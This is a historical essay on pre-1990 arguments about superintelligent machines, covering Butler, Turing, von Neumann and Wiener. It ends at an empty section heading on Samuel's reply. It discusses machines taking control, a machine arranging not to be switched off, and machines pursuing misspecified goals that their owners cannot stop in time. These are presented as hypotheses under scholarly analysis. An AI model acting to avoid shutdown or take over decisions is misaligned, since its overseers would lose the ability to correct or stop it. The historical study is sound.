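# Early arguments about risks from superintelligent machines, before 1990

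## What the terms mean and what came before the computer

Between the 1940s and the 1980s, a small number of mathematicians, engineers and writers argued that machines could come to exceed human intelligence, perhaps quickly, and that people should think about the dangers beforehand. Alan Turing and John von Neumann, two of the founders of computing, raised the possibility around 1950. The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in the 1960s, and by the 1980s a few writers were proposing what to do about it. The machines of the time could do very little, so these thinkers had to reason about what machines might become with almost no evidence from existing ones.

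### The terms

The word "superintelligence" came into common use only after most of this writing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else falls far short of this. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at many tasks, even though they can do things no individual can. For example, Bostrom pointed out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. I. J. Good used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual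 activity.

A human-level machine has roughly the general problem-solving ability of an adult. The ability must be general, since a pocket calculator already does arithmetic better than anyone.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence that happens because machines design better machines, which then design still better ones. It differs from ordinary technical progress because each round produces a better designer for the next. Improvement in computers that comes from the work of human engineers is not an intelligence explosion, no matter how fast it is.

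Takeover means that machines, rather than people, come to make the decisions that determine what happens in the world. It requires no violence and no ill will from the machines. People could hand over the decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason.

Discussions of the subject often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence: that such machines are possible, that they may come quickly, and that they may be dangerous. The usual case for possibility is that a brain is a physical object that thinks, so another physical object might think too. That argument can't be used to predict when. A claim about speed needs rates and measurements, and it can concern either the time until a human-level machine or the time from there to superintelligence, which Bostrom treated as separate questions. For the first, he estimated the brain's computing power at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations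 a second, extended the growth of processor speeds, and found that the fastest supercomputers would reach that range between 2004 and about 2024. As Bostrom recognised, this estimate covers only hardware. A fast enough computer would also need the right program to be a human-level machine.

Whether machines would be dangerous is a separate question from whether an intelligence explosion would happen. A person can expect an explosion and still think the machines will keep to the purposes people give them, or expect a takeover spread over centuries with no explosion. A fast change is more dangerous in one way, because it leaves people less time to notice and correct a mistake. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, leaves out works that argued only that AI was possible or only predicted its arrival. It therefore omits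 Turing's most famous paper.

### What the computers could do

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as the numbers it works on. To give it a new task, the operator changes the contents of the memory without changing the circuits. On ENIAC, an earlier American machine, changing the task meant reconfiguring the electronics, which could take days. Stored programs matter to the arguments about self-improvement because a program can, in principle, alter instructions held in memory.

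Historians have put forward several machines as the first of the kind; ETHW's *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives*, an engineering history page, counts six claims in the literature. The strongest candidate for the first electronic one to run a program is the Manchester "Baby", which did so on 21 June 1948. According to the University of Manchester's history, *The Manchester Small Scale Experimental Machine*, its main memory held 32 words of 32 bits each and it had seven instructions. Within days of the first run, its builders used it to find the largest factor of 2¹⁸, or 262,144, other than the number itself. The calculation took 52 minutes and about 2.1 million instructions, though a person can find the answer, 131,072, by halving. The machine ran about 670 instructions a second, and Bostrom's lower figure for the brain is about 150 billion times greater. Within three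 years of that run, Turing and von Neumann were writing about machines that outgrow their makers.

The field of artificial intelligence got its name from a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month study by ten men. They would work from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs", more than a shortage of computing power. One of their seven topics was self-improvement. They expected a truly intelligent machine to improve itself and thought this worth studying in the abstract, but they did not discuss where it might lead.

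The meeting produced little. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 he and the others had requested, that most people came for short stays that did not always overlap, and that "there was no real joint work". Only two groups had results from working programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theory Machine, which proved theorems in symbolic logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play checkers. By 1959, the year Good first wrote of an "explosion", Herbert Gelernter had a program that proved theorems in geometry. All three programs worked in small domains with complete rules, where a move or a step in a proof is either legal or not. McCarthy said he was relying on memory, but he had organised the meeting and had no obvious reason to play down its results.

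By the 1980s the main commercial form of AI was the expert system, a program that applies many hand-written rules from one field. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) analysed one of the best known, MYCIN, which advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Each rule paired a pattern with an action. When the pattern matched facts in its database, the program carried out the action, such as asking another question or recommending an antibiotic. When used as its designers intended, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

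MYCIN had no representation of doctors, illness or death. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy observed that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. Researchers called such programs "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually gave no sign when they had reached its limits.

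Unlike MYCIN, R1 (later called XCON) went into production use. McDermott (1981) explained in *R1* that the program took a customer's order for a computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out which parts were missing or incompatible, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a Middlesex University page. The program was economically valuable, but its success was little evidence about superintelligence either way. People wrote the rules of these systems and had to rewrite them, often at great expense, when circumstances changed. MYCIN could not compare two patients, so McCarthy thought it would be difficult to modify it to learn from experience. Anyone who warned of an intelligence explosion in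 1985 could not point to a successful program that showed signs of starting one.

### Samuel Butler's argument of 1863

The fear of machines overtaking people is much older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who was farming sheep in the province and had been reading Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. His most impressive example of a machine was the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship.

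Butler began by arguing that machines had advanced by "gigantic strides" while animals and plants had advanced slowly. As evidence, he compared the lever and the pulley with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*. He thought that people, by keeping and improving the machines that served them, did for machines what natural selection does for living things. In his example, the watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and clocks might one day go extinct as watches replaced them.

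Butler next argued that people give machines more power each day, along with a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that he expected to do for machines what intellect had done for human beings. People also come to depend on machines, as more men spend their days tending them and more devote their whole working lives to improving them. Butler concluded that people would become the inferior race "in the course of ages", and he thought this was only a question of time.

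Butler expected people to be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and probably to live better under the machines' rule than in their present wild state. The machines would have good reason to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. He thought this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help. Machines were already helping to make other machines, and people wanted them to do more of it, but he thought the day when they could do it alone was remote.

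In the terms set out above, Butler more or less assumed possibility, argued that takeover would happen, and did not claim that it would come soon. The letter describes no intelligence explosion, because people make all the improvements to the machines. This also exposes a weakness in his comparison of rates. He compared the progress of machines with biological evolution, but people can use machines too, so they are not limited to the bodies that evolution gave them.

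Butler made this objection himself. *The Press* printed his article "Lucubratio Ebria" on 29 July 1865, and *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints it. The article calls it a mistake to treat machines as creatures and expect them to triumph over mankind, as "a previous correspondent of this paper" had done. It describes machines as extra limbs. A man keeps his memory in his pocket-book, an umbrella is an organ for keeping his clothes dry, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, better machines make people more capable, and there is no reason to expect a successor race.

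The disagreement is about whether the owner or the machine decides what the machine does. An umbrella can be considered a limb because its owner chooses when to open it. That description fits a machine less well the more the machine regulates itself and selects its own next action. Butler's 1863 argument therefore depends mostly on his phrase about self-acting power, but he did not explain how a steam engine with a governor would develop an intellect. The early computer scientists had much more to say about how that could happen.

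His remedy was "war to the death". He argued that people should destroy every machine and go back to the primeval condition of the race, and that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection proved that humanity's servitude had already begun. This is a trick, because it treats a practical difficulty as evidence for the theory. He still had a serious point, which is that a society that cannot live without its machines can no longer give them up, whether or not the machines are intelligent.

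Butler did not mean the proposal seriously or, by his own account, the argument behind it. He rewrote and enlarged the letter twice, and it became the chapters on machines in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country whose people have destroyed their machinery after a philosopher warned that it might evolve to enslave them. Some reviewers thought the chapters mocked Darwin. Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 to deny it, calling his own theory about machines "obviously absurd" and saying that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He explained that he wanted the novel to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by the theologian Joseph Butler. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler called the chapters an example of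 "the specious misuse of analogy" and hinted at this target without naming it.

This testimony needs some caution, since Butler admired Darwin and badly wanted to reassure him, but the rest of the record supports it. The 1863 letter contains jokes about courtship between steam engines. In July 1865 Butler published an enlarged version of the letter in a London paper, and *The Press* printed his case for the opposite view the same month. In a new preface in 1901, he recalled a second article, almost certainly "Lucubratio Ebria", that had treated machines "from a different point of view". He credited it with leading him to a theory of biology that he still believed to be sound, but gave the first article no similar credit. The first article's argument could still be better than Butler thought, and Turing referred to *Erewhon* in 1951 when he wrote that people should at some stage expect the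 machines to take control.

### What fiction added before 1950

Novelists and playwrights described how things might go wrong for people under the machines, which Butler's letter does not. The simplest version is rebellion. In "Moxon's Master", an 1893 story by Ambrose Bierce that Ascher (1962) summarised in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a chess-playing automaton loses a game and strangles its maker. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) extended the idea to the whole species. Its robots grow in power and intelligence and kill every human being but one. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines never rebel against their directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". Because almost anything a person does carries some risk, they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise the people who resist. Isaac Asimov had by then published his Laws of Robotics, the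 first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The clause about inaction requires much the same guardianship. These stories are not evidence about what real machines will do, since an author can make a robot do anything, but Williamson's describes a failure that greater obedience would make worse.

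## Turing and von Neumann on machines that outgrow their makers, 1948–1951

The machines Alan Turing described in 1951 would improve by learning, unlike Butler's, which improved only because people improved them. This gave Turing a reason to think that machines might overtake people quickly once they could think at all. In the United States, John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine more complicated than itself. In the texts of these years, neither man combined the two ideas or proposed doing anything about the danger.

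### Turing's argument for takeover

Turing made the argument in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme in Manchester on which a panel discussed a guest's talk each week. He spent most of his time on the first two steps, that people could teach a machine and that it could go on learning. He covered the rest in a few sentences at the end.

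Turing granted that engineers could make a machine elaborate enough to do well on any fixed range of tests, but he thought it would reveal its limits by repeating the same sort of mistake. He proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and letting experience turn it into one that could cope with many more situations. The machine would keep "indexes of experiences", lists of past situations, what it had done in each, and whether the result was good or bad. To choose an action, it would look up the features of its present situation and apply some rule, possibly one it had learned. The teacher would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, to mark results as good or bad. A random element would keep the lessons from completely determining what the machine did.

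Turing saw that a builder could cheat by choosing lessons that simply assembled a structure planned in advance. As a safeguard, he suggested a good schoolmaster who did not know the machine's inner workings in detail, and a mechanic who could repair the machine but not teach it. He had thus proposed a mechanism, but he had little evidence that it would work. In a BBC discussion in January 1952, he said that he had tried to teach a machine a simple operation and that this had needed a very great deal of intervention.

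Turing's case for open-ended learning came mainly from his answer to an objection based on Gödel's theorem. The theorem implies that any machine that decides mathematical questions without making mistakes must leave some of them unanswered. Critics inferred that mathematicians can do something no machine can, since they seem able to keep finding new methods. Turing replied that mathematicians make mistakes too, and that they couldn't sometimes find entirely new methods otherwise. A machine that may also make mistakes can try new methods and keep the good ones. This removes one supposed limit on what a machine could learn, but it doesn't show that a machine taught by people would keep improving after it had caught up with them.

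Turing asserted the next two steps without argument, saying that there would be "no question of the machines dying" and that they could talk to each other "to sharpen their wits". The first has some support elsewhere in the talk. The mechanic may return the machine to an earlier state, so it must be possible to save what the machine has learned, whereas a person's skills mostly die with the person. The second is weaker because people also sharpen their wits in conversation. Machines would gain an advantage only if they did it faster or better, and Turing gave no reason to expect that.

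Turing concluded from these premises that machines would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", but he gave no rate or number of years. He then said that at some stage "therefore" we should have to expect the machines to take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. This does not follow from greater intelligence alone, because a machine cleverer than its owners takes control only if it tries to or if they hand control over, and Turing did not argue for either. The whole conclusion is also conditional, since he had asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that such machines were a genuine possibility.

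Takeover in this talk needs no intelligence explosion. The machines learn and converse, but they do not design their successors.

### Switching off the power

The BBC broadcast Turing's other talk of that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May 1951. Most of it concerns whether a computer could imitate a brain. Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other calculating machine, given the right program. It can therefore imitate a brain, if the brain is a machine whose behaviour is predictable by calculation. He told listeners which parts of this argument they could reasonably challenge. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules out such predictions even in theory. The computer would also need to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, unless storage improved. The most serious problem was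 that nobody knew how to write the program. Turing compared the task to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to put on it.

Near the end, Turing turned to why people disliked the idea of a thinking machine, which might think more intelligently than they do. He said that "even if we could" keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He conceded the possibility to make a point about pride, and neither said that switching off would work nor explained how it might fail. In 1970 I. J. Good argued that a clever machine could arrange not to be switched off. Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* reports the nephew's different point that a program able to spread itself across a network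 cannot be stopped by unplugging one machine. That difficulty did not arise in 1951, when a computer was one large machine in one room.

Turing then compared the danger with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. He said people do not worry about that because they expect it to take several million years, if it happens at all. He thought the danger from machines was "much closer" and, if it came, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote". He added that it was customary to offer a grain of comfort by naming something no machine could ever imitate, but that he could offer none.

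### How worried Turing was

Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant his remarks about machines taking control. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited both talks, called the images of machines outstripping people and taking over "comic-strip" stuff, although he thought they also showed how well Turing had grasped the potential of computers. Copeland stressed Turing's statement in the January 1952 discussion that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to stand a chance in an unrestricted imitation test. An Oxford University Press blog post, *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, presents Turing as satirising 1940s newspapers, which had warned that computers would reduce people to "degenerate serfs". On this reading, the reference to *Erewhon* signalled irony, "remote" was Turing's real opinion, and the time to plan for such machines is still far off. Muehlhauser's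 *AI Risk & Opportunity* takes the takeover passage at face value, as the first statement of a "potentially rapid transition" from machine intelligence to machine takeover.

The full texts do not support the blog post's account. It has Turing citing *Erewhon* to mark his remark about the pig and the rat as ironic, but he made that remark in the May broadcast, and the reference to the novel comes from the other talk. The post also omits what Turing said next, that the new danger was closer and was "certainly something which can give us anxiety". He gave the figure of a hundred years when Newman asked about a contest between a man and a machine "with no questions barred", not as an estimate of when machines might take control.

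Muehlhauser's quotation is incomplete too. It omits *Erewhon* and the assumption made for the sake of argument, so much of the talk's playfulness is lost. Turing plainly enjoyed provoking people. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) aloud, sometimes with a giggle. Gandy also called that paper propaganda, meant to make philosophers and scientists take seriously the fact that computers could behave intelligently. The jokes are therefore poor evidence that Turing did not believe what he was saying.

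In the same paper Turing considered the objection that the consequences of thinking machines would be "too dreadful", so we should hope and believe they cannot exist. He thought this too weak to need refuting. He was rejecting the inference rather than denying the danger, since a dreadful outcome can still be possible. In the May broadcast he likewise raised the danger while discussing "irrational arguments" against the possibility of thinking machines, and then said that he himself thought it was real.

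Gonçalves (2023) reads the irony differently in *Irony with a Point*. He argues that Turing was targeting intellectuals who would give up independent thought to protect their power, and that Turing hoped machines would one day rival and surpass them. In his account, work considered intellectual would become mechanical, and machines that each learned from their own experience would help to distribute power. Gonçalves thinks Turing sincerely believed such machines were possible. Gonçalves's later essay, *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), adds that Turing feared powerful people would try to undermine intelligent machines to stay dominant. If this is right, Turing may have half welcomed the loss of control that later writers feared. This reading fits the Manchester talk, where he teased intellectuals about their fear of losing their jobs, but it fits the May broadcast less well, because there he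 described a humiliation for the whole species.

Separating the two intervals resolves much of the dispute. Turing used "remote" for the wait until machines might supersede us, and "not take long" for what would happen once machines had started to think. He could consistently expect a long wait and then a short transition, and this is the most natural reading of the two talks together. He seems to have believed that machines might well take control eventually, but to have felt no urgency about it.

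Turing's dates for the imitation test have a mixed record. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions. In the May 1951 broadcast he again chose the end of the century. This was too optimistic. At the Loebner Prize contest in January 2000, judges mistook a person for a computer ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. By 2024, *Passed the Turing Test* treated the matter as settled in its title. A five-minute conversation is easier than Newman's contest, for which Turing had estimated a hundred years, but the Oxford University Press post's statement that progress since 1952 gave "no reason to doubt" that estimate now looks mistaken.

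### How his contemporaries answered

Turing's best-known opponent was Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester. In his June 1949 lecture "The Mind of Mechanical Man", Jefferson said that when we hear that wireless valves think, "we may despair of language". He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Turing told *The Times* that the research at Manchester would try to find out how far the machine "could think for itself". He also joked that another machine would be the best judge of a machine's sonnet. He replied seriously in the 1950 paper, arguing that if the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person, and we do not normally demand this of one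 another.

Even if Jefferson was right about feeling, the argument about takeover would be unaffected. A machine that felt nothing could still make the important decisions if it made them well enough that people relied on it or could not stop it.

Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge mathematician who spoke in the same BBC series as Turing, insisted that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly", and that a programmer has to think of them all beforehand. Turing agreed that a machine can do only what we order it to, but denied that we must know what our orders will lead to, just as someone who plants a seed need not understand how it germinates. This is a good answer on originality, but it also implies that if the makers of a learning machine cannot foresee what it will do, they cannot be sure that it will do what they want.

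Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, a history of these broadcasts, found that the sceptics often explained how simple a computer's basic operations were and treated this as proof that it could not think. This argument is weak because nobody knew whether the brain's basic operations, described in a similar way, would look any more impressive. Donald MacKay, a physicist, used it in June 1950. He also made the remark most relevant to takeover, that the purposes a computer pursues "are those specified by the designer". If that always held, machines would have no ambitions of their own, but they could still take over, as the machines in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" do while obeying their designer's directive.

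Wolfe Mays, a Manchester philosopher, attacked Turing's premise about learning in a broadcast in December 1956. He argued that existing learning machines reduced their errors gradually, while a person's errors may drop suddenly, as if through insight. Jones replies that much human learning involves no such moment. A student of French, for example, gets better at the genders of nouns even though there is no insight to gain. Even where Mays was right, he was describing the machines of 1956, while Turing's claim was about what later machines could do.

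In these broadcasts the critics focused on whether machines could think. They did not dispute Turing's final claims, that thinking machines would soon surpass us and would then escape our control.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann started from an apparent conflict between machines and living things. A machine that builds another must somehow contain a full description of it, as well as equipment for carrying the description out, so it seems that a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the parts it makes. But living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become far more complicated.

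Von Neumann outlined how a machine could reproduce itself in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* in September 1948. He developed the idea in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He imagined an automaton, a machine that acts by itself according to fixed rules, floating among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts. It has three units. A builder, A, reads a coded description and assembles whatever it describes. A copier, B, duplicates the description without interpreting it. A controller, C, runs the other two in the right order, attaches the copied description to the new machine and releases it. If the description covers A, B and C together, the new machine is a complete automaton with its own description, and can reproduce in the same way.

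If the description also covers a further unit, D, the automaton builds a machine consisting of A, B, C and D, which is more complicated than the original A, B and C. But the added complexity must already be in the description. As von Neumann said in 1948, a larger product requires a presumably still larger set of instructions. An engineer or a random change in the description must supply them. He noted that random changes would mostly be lethal, though one affecting only D could pass to later generations. The instructions are also the hard part in Turing's earlier account of thinking machines, which he said would need larger computers and more complicated programs, but not more complicated computers.

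Von Neumann concluded that automata below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build automata as complex as themselves or more so. He guessed that this level was "in the millions" of parts but admitted that he had no good estimate. He said in 1949 that above this level the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive", meaning that each automaton could produce others more complex and more capable than itself, but he gave no growth rate.

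Von Neumann's threshold implies little about how fast complexity would grow. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the threshold is one million parts. An automaton with 500,000 parts is below it, and if each generation has 10% fewer parts than the last, about 174,000 are left after ten generations. A line that starts above the threshold, with two million parts, doubles in 70 generations if each generation has 1% more parts, but takes two million generations if each gains a single part. Both growing lines fit von Neumann's description, because every automaton in them builds a more complex one. At one generation a day, the line growing by 1% doubles in ten weeks and the other in about 5,500 years. At one generation every ten years, even the faster line takes 700 years.

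The example also doesn't specify whether the extra parts do anything useful, such as letting an automaton make a second product. Von Neumann wanted "complication" to mean how involved an automaton's purposeful operations are, which is closer to ability than a count of parts is, but he had no way to measure it. He said the whole subject would stay vague until someone defined the concept properly. In a manuscript he began in 1952 and never finished, he asked whether automata could evolve from less efficient to more efficient types, but said "efficiency" first needed a clearer meaning.

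Turing used a similar image for minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A reaction dies away in an atomic pile below the critical size and grows in a pile above it. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea presented to one produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few were supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. This image does concern intelligence, but it describes ideas multiplying within one mind, not a machine building a better one.

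In 1949 von Neumann removed a general reason for thinking that machines could never build machines more complex than themselves. He did not say that the builder would use its own intelligence to work out a better design, which is the step that Good added in 1959. Muehlhauser's judgement in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that von Neumann came "very close" to the idea of an intelligence explosion is therefore too generous. Von Neumann also did not expect rapid progress in the machines of his time. He told the Illinois audience that engineers might be near the limit of the complexity they could achieve without a much better theory of information, and then warned that such statements can sound ridiculous five years later.

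Von Neumann did discuss the speed of technological change in a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in a 1958 tribute, written after von Neumann's death. Ulam, who did not date the conversation, wrote that accelerating progress seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He described changes in technology and ways of life in general, and did not mention machines that improve themselves. His account shows that von Neumann thought about runaway change, but it is weak evidence that he expected intelligent machines to cause it.

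## Norbert Wiener's warning and Arthur Samuel's reply, 1950–1981

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that machines could become dangerous well before they matched people in general intelligence. During the Second World War he worked on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, and afterwards he refused to do any more military work, according to his biographer Steve Heims, who introduced a later edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In 1948 Wiener introduced the name cybernetics for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of its main ideas is feedback, in which a person or machine uses the results of one action to correct the next, as a driver does when steering.

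Turing had given the danger a few sentences near the end of each of his talks. Wiener (1960) devoted a whole article to it, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which he had first delivered as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. Arthur Samuel of IBM replied in the same journal, *Science*, in September 1960. Both men argued from Samuel's checkers program but drew opposite conclusions.

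### How the checkers program learned

No computer could work through every possible game of checkers. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) put the number of choices in a game at 10⁴⁰. Samuel's program therefore looked ahead through possible moves by both players and estimated how good the resulting positions were. Samuel designed it to learn both by storing past positions and how they had turned out, and by improving how it evaluated positions.

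The second method matters more for the dispute. Wiener explained it for general readers in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). In his example, the machine scores each possible move on three features: how much of the board it commands, how freely its pieces can move, and how many pieces it has. It multiplies these scores by weights of 9, 4 and 4, adds up the results and plays the move with the highest total. With made-up scores, a move that gets 3 for command, 1 for mobility and 0 for pieces totals 31 points. A move that gets 2 on all three totals 34, so the machine plays that one.

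An opponent who finds a trick that works against a machine with fixed weights can use it forever. A learning machine periodically reviews its past games to evaluate its weights rather than its moves. It rates weights higher if they give high totals to positions common in won games and low totals to positions common in lost ones. If it changed to Wiener's alternative weights of 10, 3 and 2, the first move above would get 33 points and the second 30, and the machine would play differently without anyone having told it to.

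Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that his program needed only 8 or 10 hours of playing time to play better than the person who wrote it. Wiener put the time at 10 to 20 hours. Samuel had given the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but had not told it how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad.

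Samuel was by his own account no expert, so beating him was not a great achievement. Wiener reported that Samuel could beat the program again after a little instruction and practice. Burck wrote in the same year that it "now consistently beats him", perhaps because Samuel had improved it. A few years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel described a much stronger version that still could not outplay the masters. But Wiener's argument did not require master-level play. He pointed out that if Samuel had foreseen everything the program would learn to do, he could have defeated it easily.

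### Why criticism comes too late

Wiener argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, and already do, which can make them dangerous as well as effective. He was responding to a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People who believed this often inferred that a machine must always remain open to human correction, so they dismissed Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control. Wiener thought their picture of machines was out of date, because the machines of Butler's time supplied only power, while those of 1960 also did some thinking and communicating.

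Wiener's evidence was Samuel's checkers program. He said that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who make them. The program does not support so strong a claim. Samuel could not predict its moves, but he could stop it at any moment, change its rules or erase what it had learned. An unpredictable machine is dangerous only if it can do harm and its owner cannot step in soon enough, so Wiener needed a further argument to show that both conditions could hold.

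Wiener also argued from speed. He allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but this could take longer than the machine needs to finish its task, and might even take generations. Their criticism would then come too late to be useful. He gave the example of a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react. The machine only has to be faster than its owner at the task for this to happen, not more intelligent.

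An off switch does not solve this problem, because someone has to know when to use it. Turing spoke in 1951 of turning off the power "at strategic moments", but did not discuss how anyone would recognise them. Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his body. In the same way, people can have full power to stop a machine and still "not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

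One of Wiener's examples fits his argument from speed poorly. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and it makes so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The machines were not too fast for him, since he had months to notice the unsold bottles. The example works better as a case of a badly chosen goal. The argument from speed is much stronger for actions that are quick and irreversible, such as launching nuclear missiles.

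Wiener thought that trouble could arise whenever two partners work at very different speeds, whichever is faster. He gave the example of science, which moves so slowly that fifty years of it are like a day in a person's life, so a scientist can see only a small part of what his work will lead to. He concluded that it was naive to assume that the faster people put new powers to use, the better.

### The purpose given and the purpose intended

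The most influential part of the article concerns goals. Wiener thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A checkers program learns from thousands of games, but a machine could not learn nuclear war from experience, because nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity before the machine had enough examples. It would have to learn from war games instead, and someone would have to write the rules for winning them. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including national survival.

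The armed forces were interested in learning machines. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, notes that the US Navy paid for the Perceptron, an early machine that learned to recognise patterns, because it hoped that a computer that could learn would help it cope with increasingly complex operations. Paying for this research is very different from letting a machine start a war, and Wiener offered no direct evidence of a plan to do that. In 1964 he said only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia was considering one.

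Wiener illustrated the problem with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A father wishes on a magic paw for £200. He soon gets exactly what he asked for, when a man from the factory where his son works comes to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering the family £200 in consolation. Wiener concluded that before people use a machine too fast for them to interfere with, they should be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire.

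Wiener did not think programmers could prevent every failure by adding whatever was missing from a machine's goal. He accepted that this would work for particular failures. For example, if a war machine might sacrifice the country, its programmers could include the country's survival in the definition of victory. "Failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, were then in fashion. He called them legitimate and useful against a danger that people already understand, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognised.

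He also explained why people seldom run into this problem in ordinary life. They start tasks without writing down everything they care about, but they compare the results with what they hoped for as they go and turn back if something is wrong. A goal that leaves something out does little harm as long as a person keeps checking, but it can be catastrophic if the checking happens inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first automobile that steered itself by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle with which he could take over.

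This is a good argument, but in 1960 Wiener had no real case to support it. The war machine and the bottle factory were hypothetical, and the monkey's paw is fiction. Samuel's checkers program was evidence that a machine can surprise its maker, but it played to win, as Samuel intended, so it was not an example of a machine pursuing a goal its maker does not want. Wiener recognised this in 1964, when he wrote that a game with strict rules for winning and losing creates no problem of this kind.

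### The clever slave

Wiener also compared intelligent machines with slaves. Slave-owners want a slave to be both intelligent, so that he can help them, and subservient, but Wiener thought that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that in ancient times a clever Greek philosopher must often have controlled the less intelligent Roman who owned him. He said that as machines operate at a higher level, the domination that Butler foresaw comes nearer.

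The obvious weakness of the comparison is that Wiener did not explain where a machine would get wishes that conflict with its owner's, whereas a captured Greek already had them. But the Greek could have run the household without wanting anything for himself. If he understood his master's business better than his master did, the master would come to rely on his advice and would eventually be unable to judge it. A machine could gain control over decisions in the same way.

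Wiener was warning about a trend, and he gave no date for when it would end. He thought that the brain was much better than any machine at the higher levels of logic, and that for a long time at least it would remain better at some level, though this level might keep moving upwards. Hong goes further than Wiener did by describing the article as if Butler's fictional domination had by then become a reality.

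### Samuel's reply

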